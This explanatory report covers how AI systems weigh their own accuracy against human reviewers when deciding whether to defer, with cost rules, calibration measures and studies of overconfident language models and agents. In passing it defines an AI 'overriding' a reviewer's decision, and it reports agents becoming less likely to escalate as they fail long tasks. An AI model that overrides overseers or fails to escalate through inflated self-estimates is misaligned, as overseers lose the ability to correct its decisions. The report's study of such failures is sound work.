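# How AI systems judge their competence against human overseers when deciding to defer

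## What deferring is and what a system must know to do it well

An AI system defers when it lets another party's answer or decision replace its own. The other party is usually a person, but sometimes another model. The choice arises whenever a system could either act alone or hand over the decision, as in medical screening, loan approval, content moderation, and long tasks carried out by software agents. To defer well, a system must estimate how likely it is to be right in each case and how likely the human is to be right, then compare the two.

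Content moderation shows how deferring differs from escalating, overriding and abstaining. On Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta (2022), one AI model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it, or send it to a human review team, which can make the final call. Suppose the post is a joke in regional slang that might be an insult. If the system sends the joke to a reviewer before acting on it, the system *escalates*, meaning it hands a case to a human during a task instead of acting on its own decision. If the reviewer answers "keep" and the post stays up for that reason, the system has *deferred*. Escalating and deferring usually go together, but a system can defer without escalating by adopting a label that another model has already produced. If the reviewer answers "keep" and the system deletes the joke anyway,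 it *overrides* the reviewer, meaning it acts on its own judgement where the human has decided or instructed otherwise. A system *abstains* if it returns no verdict, regardless of who might answer instead. Abstaining still has an effect on a live platform, since a post that nobody judges stays up.

The machine-learning literature often calls the person who receives such a case an *expert*. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), for instance, a system learns a classifier that predicts the answer and a rejector that decides whether the classifier or the expert should predict. An expert in this sense is any human or model whose answer can replace the system's, and may well be worse at the task than the system. An *overseer* is a human with the authority to approve, correct or stop the system.

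Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) illustrates the difference between a human's roles as expert and overseer. Meta found that its AI systems caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, but it leaves the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts to people. Detecting solicitation and deciding appeals are different tasks, so the figures do not show that people are worse at appeals. Even if they were, the person hearing an appeal would still be an overseer, because Meta gives that person the final decision. Authority can be a reason to defer in its own right. For now, this report treats the human only as an expert, so the only question is who is more likely to be right.

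### Why confidence alone does not settle the choice

Suppose the model is 60% sure that the joke breaks the rules. That looks like a good moment to ask someone. But if the reviewer does not know the dialect and would be right only 50% of the time, asking means trading a 60% chance of the right outcome for a 50% chance, and the system should keep the case. Now take a post on which the model is 90% sure and a specialist would be right 97% of the time. The system is far more confident here, and this is the post it should hand over. (Both verdicts assume that all mistakes cost the same and that the reviewer's time is free; the full rule puts those costs in.)

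Platforms commonly decide which posts to defer using only the model's estimates. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe a scheme with two thresholds: the platform removes posts whose expected harm is above the upper one, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers, on the reasoning that a second look most often changes the decision on borderline posts. This is reasonable if reviewers are equally good at everything, and Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer sees the truth about a post. Even so, they find two problems with fixed thresholds. First, two posts can have the same expected harm but very different uncertainty around it, and a reviewer's time does more good on the more uncertain one. Second, reviewers have limited capacity, so a threshold that suits a quiet period can send them more posts than they can handle in a busy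 one. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) drop the assumption that the human is equally accurate on every case. They imagine a model that detects melanoma and passes low-confidence cases to a doctor. It learns to pass on melanomas without pigment because it is very inaccurate on them. But if the doctor is even less accurate on these, the model should keep them despite its low confidence. If the doctor knows some illnesses well, the model should pass those on more often than its confidence alone would suggest.

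A model that learns to abstain incurs a fixed penalty for each case it passes up, whereas the penalty for a model that learns to defer is the human's error on that case. Madras and colleagues prove that the two training objectives are equivalent when the human's expected loss is the same on every case. A system that decides whether to defer using only its own confidence therefore acts as if the human were equally accurate on every case.

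How much this matters in practice depends on how unevenly errors are spread across cases. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examines photographs of the retina that doctors grade for diabetic eye disease. Doctors made errors on roughly 5.5% of the images and an algorithm working alone on 4%, while the best division of the images between them lowered the error to roughly 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images and far more than its average on a small set, which doctors could take. Part of the gain came from freeing doctors from the easy images, so that several of them could grade each remaining image and their combined opinions would be more accurate than one.

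The same unevenness may lie behind a current dispute. Meta says that its newer AI systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans when they act against violating posts. Its own employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both claims can be true, because a system that does better than humans on average can still do much worse on one dialect, and a deferral rule based on the average would send none of those posts to a person. The stakes grow as people review fewer cases. Meta has already moved roughly half of its human moderation requests to language models and plans to pass 90% for some types of content, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

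### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

*Confidence* is the system's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. People can easily confuse it with the score a moderation model gives a post. If the model gives the joke a 10% chance of breaking the rules, its answer is "keep" and its confidence in that answer is 90%. A language model can also state its confidence when asked, but the stated confidence may not track accuracy. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that when models were told to answer as an expert or as a layman, their stated confidence went up or down while their accuracy stayed much the same.

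*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 answers that a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence, 80 are right. If only 65 are right, the system is overconfident by 15 points at that level. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on six sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%.

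A system's average estimate of its own accuracy can be close to the truth even when its estimates for particular groups of cases are far off. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studied when language models act on their own prediction and when they hand the decision to a human, and inferred from this each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy. For GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the inferred estimate was 80% and the true accuracy was 78%. The two averages were close because errors on different groups of cases cancelled out. The group estimates ranged from 38 points too low, on loan applications, to 27 points too high, on Wikipedia comments that might be toxic.

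*Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose two systems each judge 100 posts and get 80 right. System A reports 80% confidence on every post, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 20 mistakes. System B reports 99% on the 80 posts it gets right and 95% on the 20 it gets wrong. It discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because its confidence averages about 98% and it is right only 80% of the time. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. System A scores 0.5, no better than chance, and System B scores 1. Real models fall between these scores. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable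 Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to predict their success on coding tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they could not.

Deferral needs both properties. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time on any group of these posts. System A compares its 80% with the reviewer's 90% and hands over everything, which requires 100 reviews and leaves about 10 mistakes. System B's lowest confidence, 95%, is still above the reviewer's 90%, so it keeps everything and makes all 20 of its mistakes. If someone corrected the 95% it assigns to the 20 posts it gets wrong to a figure near zero, System B would hand over only those posts, and about two mistakes would remain.

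### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

"Overconfidence" covers several errors that a builder has to distinguish. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) identifies three, using the example of a student who has just taken a quiz. She shows *overestimation* if she thinks she got five of ten questions right when she got three, and *overplacement* if she thinks her score was the best in the class when half the class did better (the opposite, ranking oneself too low, is underplacement). *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's estimate is exact. When researchers ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing a figure such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

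A decision to defer depends on rank, and overplacement is the only kind of overconfidence that concerns rank against others. Moore and Healy measure it by subtracting a person's true lead over someone else from the lead she believes she has. Suppose a moderation system estimates its own accuracy at 90% and the reviewer's at 80%, when the true figures are 80% and 85%. It overestimates itself by 10 points. It also estimates that it is 10 points ahead when it is 5 behind, so it overplaces itself by 15 points and keeps posts that it should hand over. A second system with the same true figures estimates its own accuracy at 90% and the reviewer's at 95%. It overestimates itself by just as much, but it has the gap right and hands the posts over as it should.

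Much of the published evidence on "overconfident" language models does not bear directly on deferral. Michael and colleagues, like Barkan and colleagues, define overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy, which is overestimation. A high score on this measure does not show whether the model would rank itself above a given human.

The *hard-easy effect* is the tendency to overestimate one's performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Moore and Healy observed it in 82 participants who took ten-question quizzes. Participants averaged 0.71 correct answers on the hard quizzes but thought they had 1.50, and averaged 8.86 on the easy ones but thought they had 8.64. When people rank themselves against others, the errors reverse. They rank themselves too low on hard tasks and too high on easy ones, because they know even less about others' performance than about their own.

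Overprecision probably deserves more attention in work on deferral than it gets. Suppose a builder checks 50 of the system's decisions and finds 40 right. The estimated accuracy is 80%, but with so few checks the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. A system that treats the 80% as exact will decide cases itself instead of deferring to a reviewer whose accuracy it puts at 78%, even though the data can't support that difference. Moore and Healy point out that overestimation and overprecision can't be told apart on a single question, because being too sure of one answer is both. Separating them requires estimates over a set of cases.

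### What an auditor has to ask

A system that almost never escalates may rate itself too highly, rate the reviewer too low, or estimate both well but fail to act on those estimates. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models assess and regulate their own processing, separates monitoring, which produces the estimate, from control, which turns it into action. There is evidence of problems with both. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but they chose badly because those estimates were too high.

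DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found instead that, across eight models, a model's estimate of its own accuracy was largely independent of its readiness to escalate. An auditor therefore has to measure both. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, behaved as though it were right 97% of the time, far above its real accuracy, yet it was among the models most ready to escalate. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate was much lower, and it would act on its own prediction more often than not once its accuracy passed about 53%.

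The questions therefore come in an order, since each answer supplies the standard for the next:

1. What is the right rule? Until the auditor knows which cases ought to go to the human, given both accuracies and the costs, no rate of escalation is too high or too low.
2. Is each estimate sound? The system's estimate of its own accuracy and its estimate of the human's need separate tests, against separate records.
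3. Is the ranking sound? Two poor estimates can put the parties in the right order, and two fairly good ones can put them in the wrong order when the parties are close.
4. Does the behaviour follow? A system can rank the reviewer above itself on a post, correctly, and delete the post without asking.

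## Setting the rule for when the human should decide

In a hypothetical example, either a moderation system or a human reviewer could judge each of 1,000 posts. Both become less accurate as the posts get harder, but the reviewer's accuracy falls faster at first.

| Posts | Number | Model right | Human right | Human's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 96% (576) | 99% (594) | +3 points |
| Middling | 300 | 88% (264) | 80% (240) | −8 points |
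| Hard | 100 | 60% (60) | 50% (50) | −10 points |
| All | 1,000 | 90% (900) | 88.4% (884) | −1.6 points |

If the reviewer decided the easy posts and the model decided the rest, each band would go to whichever is more accurate on it, and 918 posts would be decided correctly. Suppose also that the model's confidence equals its actual accuracy in each band, which is 96%, 88% or 60%. Any bad result then comes from the rule for deferring and not from a poor self-estimate.

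Getting 918 right would take 600 reviews. Whether that is worth it depends on the *cost ratio*, R, the cost of a wrong action divided by the cost of a human review. At R = 20, one wrong action costs as much as 20 reviews. In the formulas below, m is the probability that the model is right on a given case, and h is the probability that the human is.

### Selective prediction

*Selective prediction* means answering only the cases on which a model is confident enough. Its standard rule is the reject option, which Chow studied in 1970. A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and withholding the answer has a fixed loss of c. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − m, so the model should withhold its answer when 1 − m is greater than c, which means when m is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule doesn't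 require a precise estimate of m. If c is 0.2, the model needs only to determine whether m is above 0.8, so it answers whether m is 0.88 or 0.96.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for tests of language models. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With t at 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. A model that guesses at 60% confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so it does better to answer "I don't know".

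This rule is the same whoever answers instead. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as a trade-off between accuracy on the cases a model answers and coverage, the share of cases it answers. In the example, the model is 90% accurate when it answers everything, 93% when it withholds the hard posts, and 96% when it withholds the middling ones too. It seems to improve at each step because the withheld posts are not counted. But if the 400 withheld posts go to the reviewer, the reviewer gets 290 right, where the model would have got 324. Selective prediction suits a system that can leave a question unanswered, with c as the penalty for doing so.

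A confidence threshold can also miss cases that a model should defer. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. Many common classifiers learn only to tell one class from another, so they don't measure how unfamiliar a case is. A post in a dialect absent from the training data may still get a high confidence score.

### The escalation threshold

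DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a threshold for a system that can escalate, and use it as the standard for judging whether language models escalate too much or too little. Escalating costs the human's labour. Acting costs nothing if the model is right and the full cost of an error if it is wrong. If a review costs 1, an error costs R, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − m) × R. The system should escalate when that exceeds 1:

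(1 − m) × R > 1, or m < 1 − 1/R

The threshold is 75% at R = 4, 95% at R = 20 and 99% at R = 100. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the model's self-estimate raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. At R = 20, a model that overestimates its accuracy by 5 percentage points escalates only when its true accuracy is below 90%, rather than 95%.

The algebra is the same as Chow's, with 1/R in place of c. Chow's classifier takes the penalty c and gets no answer, whereas this system takes a penalty for requesting a review and gets the human's answer. The formula counts that answer as right every time because it has no term for the human's mistakes.

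At R = 20, the 95% threshold sends the middling and hard posts to the reviewer. The model gets 576 of the easy posts right and the reviewer gets 290 of the others right, for a total of 866. That is worse than either the model alone, at 900, or the reviewer alone, at 884, because the threshold sends the reviewer exactly the posts on which the reviewer is less accurate than the model. If reviewers made no mistakes, the expected loss would be 24 errors and 400 reviews, or 880 in units of one review. The true loss is 134 errors and 400 reviews, or 3,080.

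### The comparative rule

To correct this, charge the reviewer for mistakes as well. Deferring then costs 1 for the review plus (1 − h) × R for the chance that the reviewer is wrong, and acting still costs (1 − m) × R. Deferring is cheaper when

(h − m) × R > 1

The system should defer when its confidence is below h − 1/R, where h is the probability that the human is right. The escalation threshold, 1 − 1/R, is the special case of a human who is always right. At R = 20, having a reviewer who is right 80% of the time lowers the threshold from 95% to 75%.

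*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* proves the version with no penalty for asking, in which the system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, add a penalty for asking. Several works from 2026 reach the same inequality in other settings. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives it for checking the fields that software reads from financial documents, and notes that if h is no greater than 1/R, asking is never worthwhile, however unsure the model is. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, use the inequality as the baseline for judging when a language model should consult an expert.

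R is the maximum number of reviews worth doing to avert one error. Each review raises the expected number of right decisions by h − m, so averting one error takes 1/(h − m) reviews on average, and the system should defer if that number is below R. On the easy posts, the reviewer is 3 percentage points more accurate than the model, so averting one error takes about 33 reviews. On the other posts, the reviewer is less accurate than the model, so reviews would not help. The comparative rule therefore leaves every post with the model at R = 20 and sends the easy ones to the reviewer once R exceeds about 33.

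| Who decides | Reviews | Right | Cost at R = 20 | Cost at R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides all | 0 | 900 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Human decides all | 1,000 | 884 | 3,320 | 6,800 |
| Human decides middling and hard | 400 | 866 | 3,080 | 7,100 |
| Human decides easy | 600 | 918 | 2,240 | 4,700 |

At R = 20, the most accurate division uses 600 reviews to avert 18 errors, which are equivalent to only 360 reviews, so it isn't the best division overall. At R = 50, the same errors are equivalent to 900 reviews, so the 600 reviews are worthwhile.

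Higher stakes push the escalation threshold towards 100%, and once R passes 25, all 1,000 posts go to the reviewer. Under the comparative rule, higher stakes reduce the lead the reviewer needs over the AI to justify a review, but they never make it worth asking a reviewer who is less likely to be right. Builders who send all high-stakes cases to people by default should check that the people are better at them, unless they have a reason other than accuracy for doing so.

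Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on the model's confidence alone is optimal if ranking cases by that confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the model's lead over the other party. This condition holds if the human's accuracy is constant, or if it varies without changing the order. In the example, the two orders are exactly opposite because the model's lead is greatest where its confidence is lowest. The condition can also fail if the other party is a specialist who is good at only some of the cases, or if some labels are so noisy that neither party can do better than chance and reviewing those cases doesn't help.

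When an agent is partway through a long task, finishing it also has a cost. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small model that can hand over to a stronger one, and adds the cost of the remaining steps, as a fraction of the cost of an error, to the threshold. Suppose the stronger model is right 90% of the time, R is 20, and the remaining work costs a tenth as much as an error. The small model should then hand over if its chance of success is below 95%. By the last step, the threshold falls to 85%. This simple version compares handing over now with finishing alone and ignores the option of working a little longer before deciding, so the small model hands over somewhat too readily.

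These rules all choose one party's answer, which can waste what the other knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a model that reads a patient's vital signs and an expert who can take an oral history. From the vital signs alone, the model can narrow the diagnosis to two possibilities and is right half the time, but if it also had the oral history, it would be right every time. A system that only chooses between the model's answer and the expert's gets a weighted average of their accuracies on such cases, so a builder who can feed the human's information into the model should compare that design as well.

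### Setting R in practice

One way to set R, the cost of an error divided by the cost of a review, is to estimate both costs in money. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this for content moderation. It multiplies review time by the reviewer's hourly rate, and estimates the cost of an undetected error from the customers the business would lose. A review comes to about 0.64 of the cost of an error, so R is about 1.6 and the model should escalate only when its confidence is below about 36%. This threshold is so low that a calibrated model would never escalate a yes-or-no question, because it is always at least 50% confident in the answer it prefers. Escalating such questions can be worthwhile only if R is above 2.

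Their cost formula also counts the benefit of catching an error twice, because it charges for each error the model lets through and gives an equal credit for each error a review catches. Builders should not copy this double counting, which raises the effective R to about 3.1, twice its proper value, and moves the threshold to about 68%. A larger question is whose losses to count. Lost customers are a cost to the business, but the figure leaves out the harm to someone who receives a threat that the system failed to remove. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sensibly calls for a documented policy process where nobody can estimate the costs.

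Asking people directly is often easier than pricing an error. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, which is about medical prediction models, imagines a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. That doctor should order a biopsy when the risk is above 10%. A builder can ask a manager how many decisions a reviewer should check to prevent one mistake, and the answer is R. (The guide describes the doctor as treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The figure is nine and not ten because it leaves out the biopsy that finds the cancer, whereas R counts every review.)

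The answer will be rough, so it helps to try a range of values, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* does by varying the threshold. In the example, managers who disagree over whether R is 10 or 30 don't need to agree, because the comparative rule leaves every post with the model at either value. Under the escalation threshold, the easy posts would go to the reviewer at one value but not the other.

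A single R is often too crude, because some mistakes are worse than others. Leaving up a threat may cost 50 times as much as a review, and deleting a harmless joke only 5 times as much. With a perfect reviewer, the system would then need 98% confidence to leave a post up without review, and 80% to delete one. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) assigns different costs to these two mistakes, whether the system or the reviewer makes them. R may also change over time. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and considers a system defective if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change.

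Some builders may also want to count a model's error as worse than a human's, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. Raghu and colleagues include a weight for this. In the example, if the model's errors count double and R = 20, the reviewer should take the easy and hard posts and the model should keep only the middling ones. Even a very large weight may leave some cases with the model, because the weight has no effect where the model makes no errors.

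Each review delays other work, and the delay grows as the review queue approaches capacity. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this delay as a disadvantage of asking for a review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less accurate as escalations pile up, so each case that a system sends lowers the reviewer's accuracy, h, on the next. A builder therefore has to measure h at the workload that the rule will produce.

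If the number of reviews is fixed, the builder can start from that number. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* proves that the best policy sends the cases with the largest expected saving, and stops early if the next review would cost more than it saves. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that capping the share of cases deferred is equivalent to setting some cost per deferral. If the last post that fits under the cap offers a 2-point gain in accuracy, the team is acting as though R were 50, and can consider whether that value seems right.

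### When the human's wish is the standard

So far, each post has had a right answer that either party could miss. Other decisions depend on what a person wants. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as the human's preference, and one of their tasks is to predict which of two films a user would rate more highly. If the system can ask that user, h is 1 by definition and the escalation threshold is the correct rule. Even then, the system doesn't always need to ask. At R = 4, if it is 80% sure of the user's choice, it should pick the film without asking.

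This holds only if the person who answers is the one whose wishes count. The labels in their moderation task come from crowd-workers, and another reviewer might disagree with them. Another task is to predict whether a guest will cancel a hotel booking, and a hotel manager's prediction can be wrong. In such cases the builder has to measure h.

Many requests mix wishes with facts. A traveller is the authority on whether she wants an aisle seat, but she may be wrong that 40 minutes is long enough to change planes. A system that books her flight should set h to 1 for the seat and to an estimate of her accuracy for the connection.

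An auditor can also treat the human as infallible by accident. If the only record of right answers is the reviewer's own past decisions, the reviewer in the example scores 1,000 out of 1,000, and every post that the model got right and the reviewer got wrong counts as the model's mistake. To compare the two on a question of fact, the auditor needs a standard independent of both, such as a biopsy result or a loan's repayment record.

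### What averages hide

If a builder put only the overall averages into the comparative rule, the system would never send the reviewer in the example any posts, whatever the value of R. Yet at R = 50, handing over the easy posts lowers the total cost from 5,000 to 4,700.

The accuracy figure for each band is also an average. Suppose all 24 of the model's errors on easy posts fall among 60 posts in one dialect. The model is right on 60% of those and on all of the other 540. If the reviewer is right on 99% of the 60, the reviewer's lead there is 39 points, and at R = 20 these posts are well worth handing over. Sixty reviews would avert about 23 errors and cut the total cost from 2,000 to about 1,590. The comparative rule would have left these posts with the model if it had been applied using only the figure for the whole band.

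Raghu and colleagues therefore rank individual cases by the difference between the human's expected error and the algorithm's. On retinal photographs, separate predictors for the two kinds of error did better than a simple measure of the algorithm's uncertainty. A builder can train such predictors on records of past decisions, but dividing the cases more finely leaves fewer records in each group. Sixty posts, though enough to establish a 39-point lead, are far too few to establish a 3-point one.

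## Measuring how well the model judges its own accuracy

The comparative rule needs m, the probability that the model is right on a given case. Nobody can observe m on a single case, so the builder has to get an estimate from the model and check it against a record of right and wrong answers. The common ways of estimating m measure different things and can give different figures for the same answer.

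### Ways to obtain a model's confidence

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a builder can estimate the model's confidence by dividing the probability of the letter it chose by the total probability of all the answer letters. If B gets 0.54 and the other three letters get 0.06 in total, the confidence in B is 90%. This works only for short answers, and it is unreliable when the model reasons in writing first. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Some companies also withhold some or all of these probabilities. Michael and colleagues could get none from OpenAI's o3, and only those of the five most likely tokens from GPT-4o.

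Almost any model can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage. Michael and colleagues compared stated percentages with token probabilities on GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The stated percentages were usually slightly better calibrated, and the token probabilities tended to be higher. But stated percentages are coarse. Ordinary chat models gave a multiple of five 91% of the time, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so 61% of the time. The stated percentage also depends on how the request is worded, as Xu and colleagues found when they told models to answer as an expert or a layman.

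A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, five times each, with and without an irrelevant passage in the text. Where the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage cut accuracy from 62% to 49%. A consistency score, which equals 1 when all five answers match, only slipped from 0.88 to 0.87. (Akimitsu set the randomness of the models' output to its minimum, and a higher setting might have produced more disagreement.)

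The last method is to ask the model to forecast whether it will succeed before it attempts the task. Only this method can prevent a failed attempt, but it can't detect mistakes the model makes during the attempt. A forecast is also hard to get from a reasoning model, which may solve a short task in its hidden reasoning before it gives the forecast.

An agent on a long task can update its forecast as it works. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the forecast should be about whether the whole task will succeed, because many next steps may be acceptable and only the outcome shows which were good enough. It also warns against pooling forecasts from different steps and tasks into one score. If long runs fail more often, for example, a model that lowers its confidence with every step will seem to predict failure.

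### Forecasts of success

In the first of three experiments, Barkan and colleagues had models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 Python tasks and estimate their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The researchers warned them in the prompt that failure would be a very costly mistake. Every model still overestimated its chances, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. More capable Claude models overestimated themselves less than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

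In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave models a chance to learn from their results. Each model saw 512 sequences of nine tasks, chosen so that it could solve half of the tasks, and was told the outcome of each task it attempted. On the ninth task, every model's average forecast of its chance of success was still above 50%.

In the third experiment, five OpenAI and five Claude models tried to fix 499 problems in real software, with up to 70 tool calls (commands that the model runs) for each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each problem. The Sonnet models' confidence first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved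 their discrimination. It then rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, until their discrimination was worse than at the start. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

An agent with this pattern becomes less likely to escalate the longer it works on a task it will fail. The threshold in Shaikh's rule also falls as less work remains, which makes a late handover even less likely. Asking the agent again once the work is finished may help, since several Sonnet models discriminated significantly better when they reflected on the answer they had submitted.

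The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and their immediate successors made the same error. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35% of a set of coding tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. All three overestimated their success, whether they estimated it before the work, after it, or through an adversarial review of it.

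A more recent model also overestimated its ability in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged 62%, but it resolved 9 of them, or 10%, between August 12 and September 1, 2026.

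| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts were far too high but still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. Khaitan and colleagues also report the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. Forecasting 10% every time would have scored about 0.09, but would not have helped in choosing which problem to try first.

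### Why hard tasks produce overestimation

Open conjectures are among the hardest tasks, and difficulty has a large effect on these results. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 98% of reading questions from a college entrance exam correctly, with an average confidence of 84%. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, its accuracy fell to 42%, but its confidence fell only to 81%.

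Reading passages and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that uses only one kind of question. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other questions change the sex, the starting age or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability that each guess falls within the margin.

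With a margin of 1 year, the 11 models averaged 34.2% confidence, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they averaged 80.5% confidence, and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right. The models therefore overestimated themselves by about 25 points on the hardest questions and underestimated themselves by about 12 on the easiest. Moore and Healy found this same hard-easy effect in people.

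Michael and colleagues measured how much each model's overconfidence grew as the questions got harder, on a scale where 0 means that confidence fully adjusted to difficulty and 1 means that it did not adjust at all. The scores varied widely. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and GPT-4o 0.60, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.09 and DeepSeek-R1 0.05. The last two often seemed to be recalling the life tables from their training data, which probably improved their scores. Overconfidence still grew with difficulty among answers that showed no sign of such recall. All 11 models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

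Michael and colleagues attribute much of the effect to *regression to the mean*. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and noise pulls average confidence towards the middle of the scale. In a hypothetical example, a moderation model judges 1,800 posts, 600 at each of three levels of difficulty. On half the posts at each level, its stated confidence equals its true accuracy at that level. On the other half, its confidence is random, with an equal chance of being 95%, 75% or 55%.

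| Posts | States 95% | States 75% | States 55% | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 100 | 100 | 85% | 95% |
| Middling | 100 | 400 | 100 | 75% | 75% |
| Hard | 100 | 100 | 400 | 65% | 55% |
| Accuracy at that confidence | 85% | 75% | 65% | | 75% |

Across all posts, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the model does not overrate itself overall. But it underestimates its accuracy by 10 points on easy posts and overestimates it by 10 on hard ones. A random figure can only be correct or too low on an easy post, and correct or too high on a hard one.

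The bottom row shows a separate problem, since the model states 95% but is right only 85% of the time. This is because 200 of those 600 posts are harder ones that got a high figure by chance. A system that acts only when it is confident will decide these posts itself, so an auditor should check accuracy on the cases a system doesn't defer, as well as overall. The same kind of selection probably widened the gap that Khaitan and colleagues found, because the model chose its own problems and listed only those with high forecasts.

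Now suppose the model states 75% whenever it has no information about a post, instead of a random figure. It is then perfectly calibrated, because it is right on 95% of the posts where it states 95%, and likewise at 75% and 55%. But its average confidence is still 85% on easy posts and 65% on hard ones. Even a perfectly calibrated model can therefore show a hard-easy effect. The effect shows that the model cannot fully tell hard cases from easy ones, and adjusting its percentages cannot supply the missing information.

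Noise cannot explain all of the LifeEval results. In the example, noise leaves average confidence equal to average accuracy. Michael and colleagues found roughly this for the reasoning models, which averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy. But the chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy, so they were also overconfident overall, by about 14 points.

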